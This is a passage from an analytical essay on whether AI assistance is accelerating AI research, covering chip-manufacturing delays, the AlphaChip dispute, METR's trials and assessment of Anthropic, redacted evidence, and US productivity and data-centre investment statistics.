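New manufacturing technology takes longer. Simulations can narrow the choice of materials or transistor shapes, but engineers still have to make test wafers to find out what a factory can produce reliably. Some advances also require new machines, such as those from the Dutch company ASML, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine patterns. Chipmakers can't use an improved machine until ASML has built it and they have installed it.

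A second Forethought note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, gives rough times for the stages that involve factories.

| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Starting to print a new chip design | Weeks |
| Fitting new technology into existing factories | Months |
| Printing as many AI chips as already exist | About 12 months |
| Building a new factory | Years |

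The 12-month figure is based on Nvidia's revenue from AI chips, which has doubled about every year. If part of that growth comes from higher prices, replacing the stock would take longer.

Suppose Nvidia designs a chip that is twice as fast, and factories switch to it at once. After a year, the world has its old chips and an equal number of new ones. Total computing power has tripled, which is only 50% more than if the factories had kept making the old design. A program that did the same work with half the computing would have doubled the useful capacity of every chip immediately.

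Companies in a hurry would therefore start with the quickest improvements. Davidson and colleagues expect them to exhaust software improvements first, then turn to new chip designs that existing factories can make, and only later to advances that need new equipment. A single company could get new chips sooner than the 12-month figure suggests by taking a larger share of production for its main training runs. AI labour might also shorten some of the delays, for example by finding faster ways to build factories.

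### What AI has done in chip design so far

The best-known case is AlphaChip, which Google announced in 2020 and described in *Nature* in 2021. It handles one part of chip layout, placing large blocks such as memory units. It places them one at a time, receives a score for the finished arrangement, and learns over many attempts which choices lead to good scores. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, quote Google's claim that AlphaChip produces a layout in under six hours.

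Google also said that AlphaChip saved thousands of hours of human work on each new generation of its AI chips, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip*. That saving is useful but small compared with the whole project. An engineer works about 2,000 hours a year, so 6,000 hours, for example, would be a year's work for three people.

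Critics doubt that the method was better than what engineers already had. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, drew on two outside evaluations and concluded that the method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing, an algorithm that makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer of those that worsen the result. Markov's later article, *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, adds that the *Nature* paper left out important steps and most of the data needed to reproduce its results.

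*Updates Spark Uproar*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the dispute revived in September 2024, when Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called the layouts "superhuman". Google replied that one of the outside tests had not let the program learn from earlier chips, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too soon. These are serious objections, since the method is supposed to improve with experience. Google's use of AlphaChip for several of its own chips is good evidence that the layouts work, but it doesn't show that other methods would have done worse.

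More recent research is still largely about layout quality. *See it to Place it* (2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that understands images and text, to guide an older layout program called ChiPFormer. It finds that including just one example in the model's instructions is enough to improve the layouts. The tests use public sets of benchmark chips from 2004 and 2005 and an open-source processor.

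*DiversePlace* (2026) criticises the early learning-based methods as slow and often poor at handling large chips or obeying layout rules. It also notes that most learning-based methods still aim mainly for short wires. Researchers usually check only afterwards whether signals will arrive on time and whether all the connections will fit, so a good score for wire length doesn't guarantee a better chip.

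None of these results measures how much sooner a chip reaches volume production. If a project takes two years and layout takes two months, instant layout saves at most 8% of the time. AlphaChip and its successors automate only one step, so they are a poor guide to the effects of abundant AI labour. AI engineers able to do all the computer-based work could save much more time, but manufacturing would still take as long.

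### Better chips and more chips

The world can increase its computing power by improving chips or by making more of them. The Forethought notes treat these as two feedback loops. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, ASML and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and the better chips run more and better AI researchers. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine and transport the raw materials, and build and run the factories.

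| Loop | Chance that it could sustain acceleration alone | Possible improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 50% | About 10^12-fold |
| Chip technology | About 65% | About 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | About 80% | About 10^5-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

The chances are rough judgements that assume AI has fully automated the work in question and that regulation and other human obstacles don't interfere. The loops can also reinforce one another, because their values of r add. If software had an r of 0.7 and chip technology an r of 0.5, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could. Davidson and colleagues therefore put the chance at about 75% for software and chip technology combined, and at about 90% for all three loops.

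Chip production has the highest chance because its returns can be estimated without historical data. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, which gives an r of 1. Better robot designs raise r above 1, and scarcer minerals lower it. In the past, innovation has more than made up for such scarcity. The argument is convincing if robots can do every job. If even one essential job in mining, construction or factory maintenance still needed people, doubling the number of robots would less than double output.

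A loop that is likely to accelerate may still be slow. Suppose the number of chip factories takes five years to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Growth accelerates, but after five years there are only twice as many factories. Now suppose software first doubles in three months, and each later doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Growth slows down, but software still improves about 450-fold in the same five years.

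Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first. Chip research would come later because much of its knowledge passes from experienced engineers to their juniors and never reaches AI companies, and because physical experiments make it harder to check an AI system's work automatically. Production would come last because it needs advanced robots.

They describe three plausible outcomes. Software and chip technology may be too weak to accelerate by themselves, so rapid progress has to wait for robots to build factories. Software may instead improve rapidly, by about a thousandfold, and then stall while chips keep improving slowly. Or software may rapidly improve a millionfold or more and produce AI good enough to shorten the delays in chip-making, so that the slower loops start quickly. The last outcome requires AI labour to speed up physical work as well as design.

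### Physical limits

Returns to research fall as a technology approaches physical limits, so an r of 5 can't last indefinitely. For chips, an important limit is the energy each calculation uses. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary chips erase bits constantly. Davidson and colleagues estimate that energy efficiency could improve about a hundredfold with current chip technology, and about a millionfold if entirely new technology approached Landauer's limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further.

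At the historical rate of 35% a year, a hundredfold improvement takes 13 years and a millionfold improvement takes 39. In the example where research effort jumped 6.25-fold and stayed there, a hundredfold improvement takes about three and a half years, if energy efficiency improves as transistor counts did. A millionfold improvement takes 34 years, even if β stays at 0.2 all the way to the limit. This is only five years less than at the historical rate because past effort grew every year, while effort in the example stays flat after the jump. AI labour could thus bring the next decade of chip progress forward by many years but make much less difference in the long run, unless equipment and test production also expanded.

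## Trials and internal measurements of AI-assisted research

In the histories of chips and software, researchers' numbers, equipment and experiments all grew together. Isolating what AI help adds requires comparing the same kind of work with and without it. In a randomised trial, chance decides which tasks or people get the help, so a consistent difference between the groups must come from the help. The trials so far have mostly covered programming, which is only part of AI research, and most of the evidence about the rest comes from inside AI companies.

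### Trials with programmers

In early 2025, METR let experienced open-source programmers use AI on a random selection of their tasks. According to a METR note (Kwa, 2026), tasks took about 20% longer with AI, but the programmers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown finding is now out of date, since it concerns models of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation and programmers who were still new to such tools. The programmers' mistaken impressions matter more today, because many later estimates of AI's benefits rely on people judging their own work.

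METR repeated the trial with newer models. In a progress report for February, METR (2026) concludes that the newer models probably do speed programmers up, but that the trial's design had become unreliable. Programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. In an update on the trial, METR (2026) quotes one who compared it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Participants chose which tasks to include, and some left out tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI.

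Suppose a programmer's tasks each take ten hours, and AI cuts half of them to two hours but doesn't affect the rest. Average time falls by 40%. If the programmer keeps half of the tasks that benefit out of the trial, the measured fall is only 27%. As AI becomes more useful, voluntary trials are likely to understate its benefit by more. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, with higher pay to persuade people to follow the rules. It is also considering using records of how programmers use AI in ordinary work.

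### Trials of research

Unlike a programming task, which ends when the program works, research can always go further, with diminishing returns. METR has therefore also studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The contest's long record of human contributions makes it possible to work out how much progress each additional amount of effort produced. AI agents can then work on the same problem with the same hardware, eight Nvidia H100 chips.

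A curve of progress against spending is more informative than a single speed-up figure. In a hypothetical example, suppose $1,000 of AI work finds improvements that took $20,000 of human labour to find, and a further $19,000 of AI work finds nothing. Measuring only the first $1,000 would show a twentyfold gain, even though AI did no better than people over the full $20,000.

The speedrun's model has only 124 million parameters, so improvements that work there may not work in the far larger models that companies sell. Training such a model is only one stage of AI development. And because each test takes only minutes on eight chips, the contest can't show whether a shortage of experiments would slow an AI company's progress.

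A better trial would vary labour and experimental compute separately, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. One group of research teams would get extra AI labour, another extra chips, a third both, and a fourth neither. Ho and Whitfill propose part of this design, giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also suggest testing how often algorithms that succeed in small training runs also succeed in large ones, and measuring how much past software progress came from better data. They concede that only a few organisations have enough compute to run such tests at the scale of the largest models.

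Using AI labour in such a trial would make the effects easier to detect, because a company could give some teams ten times as many AI agents but could not hire ten times as many good researchers for a few months. In the CES formula with equal starting weights, doubling a team's labour speeds it up 1.33-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.46-fold if σ is 2, a gap small enough for ordinary differences between teams to hide. With ten times the labour, the figures are 1.8 and 4.3.

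Teams short of chips might distort the trial's results by borrowing chips from colleagues or switching to projects that need fewer, much as programmers avoided working without AI. Teams also learn from one another's discoveries, which would make their results harder to compare. As of early December 2026, no AI company appears to have published such a trial.

### What the companies' figures measure

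Without such trials, outsiders have to rely on figures from the companies and on surveys.

| Figure | Change | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic, January 2025 to May 2026 | From low single digits to over 80% | Tasks |
| Research and development work at Anthropic that AI completes with only high-level supervision, March to August 2026 | From 1% to 26% | Tasks |
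| Code merged per contributor per day at Anthropic, compared with 2021–2024 | 8-fold | Tasks |
| Technical workers' estimates in a METR survey | About 2-fold | A worker's productivity |
| Anthropic staff's estimates, March 2026 | 4-fold | A worker's productivity |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | AI progress |

Chan and colleagues report the two percentages, and Kwa reports the code figures and the survey figures. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the growth in benchmark scores. None of these figures directly measures research output, such as how fast Anthropic's researchers find better algorithms.

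A company can automate a large share of tasks and gain much less in output. Suppose AI now does, under light supervision, work that used to take 26% of staff time. If staff spend the time saved on their other work, they get through 35% more of it. The share of code written by AI is even less informative, because it doesn't measure how much time the code saved or whether anybody needed it.

OpenAI and Google have also reported that staff use AI in nearly all their technical work, according to Chan and colleagues. Such wide use doesn't show that AI is a good substitute for a researcher. AI can sometimes judge better than human experts which research ideas will succeed or which next step is worth taking. But OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some debugging tasks, taken from the company's own research, that experienced staff could complete in hours or days.

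### How eight times the code becomes much less research

Suppose a researcher spends four days programming an experiment and then waits six days for the result. If AI makes the programming eight times as fast, it takes half a day, and the whole cycle shrinks from ten days to six and a half. The researcher can then complete about 1.5 times as many experiments in the same period. If programming took no time, the figure would be about 1.7. The researcher could avoid waiting by running several experiments at once, but only while there are chips to spare.

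Kwa makes a more general calculation from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. He assumes that researchers spent half their time programming before AI, that AI doesn't help with anything else, and that σ between programming and their other work is 1. A researcher's output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. To estimate how much this speeds up research, Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With no extra compute, research speeds up by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

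The estimate of 2.83 barely changes with other values of σ, which here concerns programming and a researcher's other work, not labour and experimental compute. If programming and other work are complements, researchers who program faster will soon spend less time on it, so only an enormous speed-up could have produced eight times as much code. If they are substitutes, researchers will spend more time programming, and a smaller speed-up is enough. In Kwa's figures, the size of the speed-up and the time spent programming offset each other.

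| σ | Speed-up per hour of programming | Share of time now spent programming | Gain in a researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

Kwa doubts that programming is more than 23 times as fast or that Anthropic's contributors spend less than 17% of their time on it, and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. This would be useful evidence about weak links within research, but the estimate depends on taking the eightfold figure literally.

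AI may simply write longer programs. Ten programmers in METR's 2025 trial had tasks both with and without AI, and they added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. Adjusting for this with Kwa's central estimate of 1.83, the real increase in Anthropic's code is about 4.4-fold. A σ of 0.3 would then require programming to speed up 20-fold and take up 11% of working time, which is more plausible. If AI also helps less with important code than with routine code, researchers' output rises 1.8- to 2.1-fold and research speeds up 1.4- to 1.5-fold.

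People also write programs they could do without. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR build a tool to draw all the connections between a project's tasks, and redo a project's entire statistics for a single check. Allowing for all this, Kwa thinks coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, and that 2.5 times is a reasonable central guess. Others at METR disagree. The calculation may also be too low, because it leaves out AI's help with reading, planning and writing.

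Growth in compute may have sped up research about as much as AI help with programming has. Kwa reports that compute is tripling every year. If compute has a weight of 0.45, this speeds up research by a factor of about 1.6 in a year, compared with 1.77 from all the AI help with programming since 2024.

Staff may run short of attention as well as chips. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes human attention as the bottleneck, and reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff built tools to monitor the agents instead.

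They also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This avoids comparing keen users with reluctant ones, but people may take up a new tool just when they have a lot of work. The gains include more sales per salesperson and more contracts processed, so they reflect productivity across the company, not only in research.

### Asking researchers how much AI helps

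Surveys can cover parts of research that leave no trace in the code, but respondents have to imagine how they would have worked without AI. In its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) distinguishes the speed of their work from its value. A researcher who uses AI to make a chart in one hour instead of 20 has made it 20 times as fast, but if they would never have spent 20 hours on it, they have gained much less than 20 hours' worth of research. METR therefore expects questions about speed to give inflated answers. Questions about value are closer to what matters for progress but harder to answer. METR checked whether people's answers to different questions agreed, although even consistent answers could all be wrong in the same direction.

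Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in their own output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff lost all AI assistance but worked four times as fast at everything, including programming, meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considers a gain of this size very unlikely.

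In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic concluded that AI-driven acceleration was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its progress. AI helped mainly with engineering and less with deciding what to investigate. A fourfold gain in labour can produce less than a doubling of progress if labour's weight in research is low enough. With a weight of 0.55, the gain speeds up research 2.1-fold, but with a weight of one third, which Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI imply, it speeds up research only 1.6-fold.

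Such evidence can be fragile. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used an earlier survey of its own to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that the survey was weak evidence for this. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

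### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study so far covers only Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague reviewed that person's work.

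METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025, including scores for models Anthropic hadn't released.

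| Estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

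The score measures AI progress, including gains from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster than before, so something else must explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. If the figure is right, 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, which raised the pace about 1.7-fold.

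AI did this by working with people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without them, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon be able to.

A further limitation is that benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for AI systems to practise. The finding is therefore as consistent with the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe as with a broad one. The best models also get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further gains hard to see. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the same difficulty with METR's tests of public models.

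### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and explained that the information could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI are missing too, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

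Readers can therefore check the benchmark calculation but not the explanation for it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important testimony about experimental compute, but without the underlying analysis, outsiders cannot tell whether METR found experiments to be plentiful or just not yet scarce enough to stop progress.

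Anthropic's estimates had been rising for months. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version put the central estimate just below twofold. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true speed-up was more than twofold. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

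The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. The policy applies if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

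### Faster research or a late breakthrough?

A single good idea can cause a sudden rise in benchmark scores. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, suggests that this may have happened at Anthropic. The industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason step by step. Those models account for the change, and nobody credited it to coding agents, which weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's own scores didn't begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic was late to benefit from large-scale training in reasoning.

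This serious alternative explains why the two companies each sped up about once. It may also help explain why METR's estimate is lower when all developers are included, since the industry as a whole had sped up earlier. METR thinks factors other than AI help probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It credits AI with most of the acceleration that remains a year later, but its reasons are not public.

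More data would help distinguish the explanations. If reasoning training is the only cause, Anthropic's pace should level off at its new rate. If AI help is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as the models improve, and OpenAI should speed up a second time, unless the growing difficulty of finding new ideas cancels the gain.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's progress sped up or just jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that scores from released models could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and Mowshowitz argues that they make the single jump untenable. They do make it less likely, but they cover only a short period.

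### Working backwards from AI progress to labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Part of AI progress comes from training compute, whose growth hasn't sped up. If compute and software normally contribute equally, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Researchers also need experiments to find better software. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and σ is 1, tripling software progress without extra compute takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find sooner when progress is faster, so Cotra estimates a productivity gain of perhaps tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty.

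Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Giving each researcher nine assistants would usually achieve less, since a team of ten seldom does ten times as much as one person. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's figure. Such reports may be unreliable, since programmers in METR's 2025 trial mistook a slowdown for a speed-up. A twelvefold gain is also hard to reconcile with staff lacking the time to read what their agents write.

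The required gain falls quickly if the acceleration is smaller. The next table repeats Cotra's calculation for three possible contributions by AI. The lowest takes METR's estimate for all developers and attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, and the middle one does the same with the main estimate for Anthropic. The calculations use the CES formula with equal weights and leave out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

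| Pace of AI progress due to AI help | Pace of software progress | Labour gain needed, σ = 1 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 times normal | 1.64 times | 2.7-fold | 3-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 1.72 times | 2.44 times | 6-fold | 10-fold | Impossible |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9-fold | 22-fold | Impossible |

With a σ of 0.5, no amount of labour can speed up research more than twofold, so METR's main estimate would be strong evidence against that value. It would be compatible with a σ of about 0.7, the figure for American manufacturing, at which the limit is sixfold. The lower estimate is compatible with all these values and, if σ is 1, requires a labour gain no larger than the 2.8-fold gain Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code. All these conclusions change if software normally contributes more than half of progress, or if better algorithms let the same chips run more useful experiments.

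Outsiders could narrow the range considerably with a few numbers from the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside each company, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and the computing that runs AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic has at least some of these figures, since METR saw its estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic withholds them on the grounds that they could speed up its competitors, and the same reason would apply to any other company METR might study.

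## What the wider economy's data show

AI companies can keep figures about their research private, but any large effect of AI on output should eventually appear in public statistics. So far, the clearest effect is a surge in spending on data centres, while productivity gains are much harder to find.

### Spending on data centres

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by four economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found a steep rise in investment, higher prices for some goods, and only small effects on employment and productivity. The economists published it in November 2026 but had done most of the analysis in June. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives these figures.

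| Measure | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for new data centres | Over $1 trillion, up from almost $300 billion in 2024 | 2025 |
| Projected investment related to data centres | Over $880 billion a year, more than 2% of GDP | End of 2027 |
| Consumer prices of video, audio, photographic and computing goods | Up nearly 8%, after falling about 3% a year | 12 months to March 2026 |
| Workers who use AI in their jobs | Over 40%, but only about 10% every day | Early 2026 |
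| Firms that use AI | About 20% in the Census Bureau's survey, 58–78% in others | Various |

The projection for 2027 assumes that builders can get what they need. Some gas turbines for generating electricity now take more than five years to arrive, up from two, and some local governments have restricted new data centres because of the power and water they use.

The price rise reverses the usual trend of computing goods getting cheaper. In the short run, AI has made some scarce inputs scarcer, as demand for memory chips and circuit boards has exceeded supply. Some software companies may also be passing on the cost of new AI features. Carollo and colleagues find that the price rises were large enough to add to overall inflation.

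Building a data centre adds to demand, but it doesn't show that AI has made production more efficient. Suppose an American company builds one for $10 billion and spends $7.5 billion of that on chips and servers from abroad. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $7.5 billion, so GDP rises by $2.5 billion, the value of what American builders and suppliers produced. GDP would rise by the same amount if the company never switched the machines on. If the company builds nothing the next year, that $2.5 billion drops out of GDP.

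A gain in efficiency would appear only when customers used the data centre to produce more with the same workers and equipment, and it would last after construction ended. The construction boom shows that investors expect to sell a great deal of AI and that chips and turbines currently have plenty of buyers.

Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, used the Federal Reserve's 284-equation model of the economy to estimate how much this demand has added to GDP. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) compares the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending exceeded that trend by 1.3% of GDP.

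Furman assumes that three quarters of the extra spending went on imports, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. In the simulation, GDP is also about 0.3% higher. The boom in AI companies' shares has made shareholders richer and more willing to spend, and including this effect raises the GDP gain to about 0.6%. Even the larger figure amounts to less than 0.3 percentage points of growth a year since the extra construction began in mid-2024.

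The share of imports is uncertain. Carollo and colleagues put it at about half, which would double the part left for American producers to 0.65% of GDP. Imported equipment also adds to output in the countries that make it, so the effect on world output is larger than these American figures.

Some of the new spending has replaced other spending. The economy was already close to full employment, so in the simulation the central bank raises interest rates, which discourages house-building. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) likewise finds that data centres are pushing interest rates up and that weaker housing investment offsets this for now.

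If data centre construction and the gains in AI shares both disappeared, the model predicts growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after. The simulation leaves out any productivity gains. Furman believes a small productivity gain has begun, but calls the signs debatable.

### Productivity so far

More efficient production should raise output per hour of work. On 8 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave the following growth rates for American business outside farming.

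| Period | Growth in output per hour, annual rate |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

The last figure, which the Bureau first put at 3.6%, means that output per hour rose by about 1.2% in three months. Single quarters are erratic, so growth over the past year is a better guide. That was 2.4%, only slightly above the average since 1947. In manufacturing, which would have to supply the machines for any very rapid expansion, output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year.

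Growth has clearly been faster since 2019 than in the decade before. Carollo and colleagues think this probably reflects causes that predate generative AI. Imas partly disagrees. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he initially wrote that gains measured in individual workplaces were not yet visible in national statistics, but he changed his mind in March 2026 because of a large upward revision to the data.

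Comparing industries should help show whether AI is raising productivity, because AI ought to help banks and software firms before it helps builders. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note from July 2026, Soto, Thieu and Allen sort industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services. But the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady, so the difference gives little sign of a new effect from AI. Productivity may tend to grow faster in the exposed industries anyway.

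Surveys of executives show why the statistics might not have moved yet. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit most of them and verify their identities, which makes the answers more reliable than those from ordinary paid online surveys.

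In the survey, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled their output during that time, their total output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%.

They expect a larger effect over the next three years.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Average answer |
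|---|---|
| Productivity, all four countries | +1.4% |
| Productivity, United States | +2.25% |
| Output, all four countries | +0.8% |
| Employment, all four countries | −0.7% |

The American figure is about 0.7 percentage points a year, which would be a noticeable improvement on ordinary growth of about 2%. Across the four countries, firms expect to take almost half of the productivity gain as a smaller workforce rather than as higher output. This would make sense if they doubted that customers would buy much more. However, executives answered only for their own firms, so the totals leave out new companies and any extra spending that higher incomes might bring. The survey also predates most of the AI models released in 2026.

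Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives of American firms and found a similar gap. Executives believed that AI had raised productivity by more than their firms' figures showed. The gap probably exists because the extra revenue takes time to arrive. Most firms had bought subscriptions to AI tools and little new equipment, unlike firms in earlier waves of technology. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), a column on the same survey, adds that the gains seem to come more from new products and higher demand than from lower costs. The extra revenue may not arrive, however, since METR's 2025 trial showed that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

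Some real gains may also be missing from the statistics. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If a law firm uses AI to do the same work for half the price, and the statistics don't fully account for the lower price, the firm will seem to have produced less. When firms use AI as an intermediate input, its benefits also appear in the output of many industries and are hard to trace back to AI.

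### Do consumers treat sectors as complements?

How much today's small effects could grow depends partly on how readily people replace expensive things with the things AI makes cheap. Economists estimate this from long records of prices and spending. In simplified form, they fit an equation like

log(spending on services / spending on goods) = constant + (1 − σ) × log(price of services / price of goods) + effect of income

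Suppose people initially spend half their money on services, and services then become twice as expensive relative to goods. If income has no effect, the share spent on services rises to 67% if σ is 0 and to 59% if σ is 0.5, and stays at 50% if σ is 1. But the share could also rise to 67% with σ at 1 if people became richer and chose to spend more of their income on services. To separate the two causes, economists need data in which incomes and relative prices don't always move together.

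Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013), in *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, did this for agriculture, manufacturing and services in the United States from 1947 to 2010. They found that the answer depends on how one defines a sector. One method counts the whole price of a cotton shirt as spending on manufactured goods. The other splits the price among agriculture for the cotton, manufacturing for making the shirt, and services for selling it, according to the value each added.

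In data on whole purchases, rising incomes explain most of the shift in spending, and a formula with σ close to 1 fits well. The formula also includes fixed amounts that allow for income, so its σ isn't exactly the elasticity of substitution. In data on value added, relative prices matter much more, and the best fit has σ close to 0, which means people want the three sectors' contributions in almost fixed proportions.

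The ceiling formula gives very different results for these two values. If σ were close to 0, making manufacturing free would add almost nothing to output beyond what its former workers and machines could produce elsewhere. Models that add up the value created in different tasks, such as Jones and Tonetti's, are closer to the second method, which supports their assumption that σ is low. Herrendorf and colleagues warn against estimating σ with one method and using it in a model based on the other. An estimate for three large sectors is also weak evidence about individual tasks, because people can replace a taxi with a bus far more easily than they can replace food with haircuts.

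Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, studied 39 countries since the Second World War, along with household spending in the United States and India. Earlier formulas assumed that the effect of income on the mix of spending fades as people get richer. The data show no sign of this, so Comin and colleagues used a formula in which the effect persists. In their model, rising incomes account for over 73% of the predicted movement of workers between sectors within countries. They got similar results when they measured sectors by value added, although Herrendorf and colleagues had found prices to be more important on that measure.

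If prices drive the shift in spending, it will move towards whatever AI fails to make cheaper. If incomes drive it, spending will move towards whatever people want more of as they get richer, which in the data from both rich and poor countries is mainly services. In the past, this was usually work that machines did poorly. But many services, such as legal advice, accounting and much of education, consist largely of the cognitive work that AI does best. Higher incomes could then increase the share of spending on things AI improves, at least until people had enough of them. More spending on services such as nursing and hairdressing would reduce that share, and estimates for the service sector as a whole can't show which effect would be larger.

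### Uneven innovation

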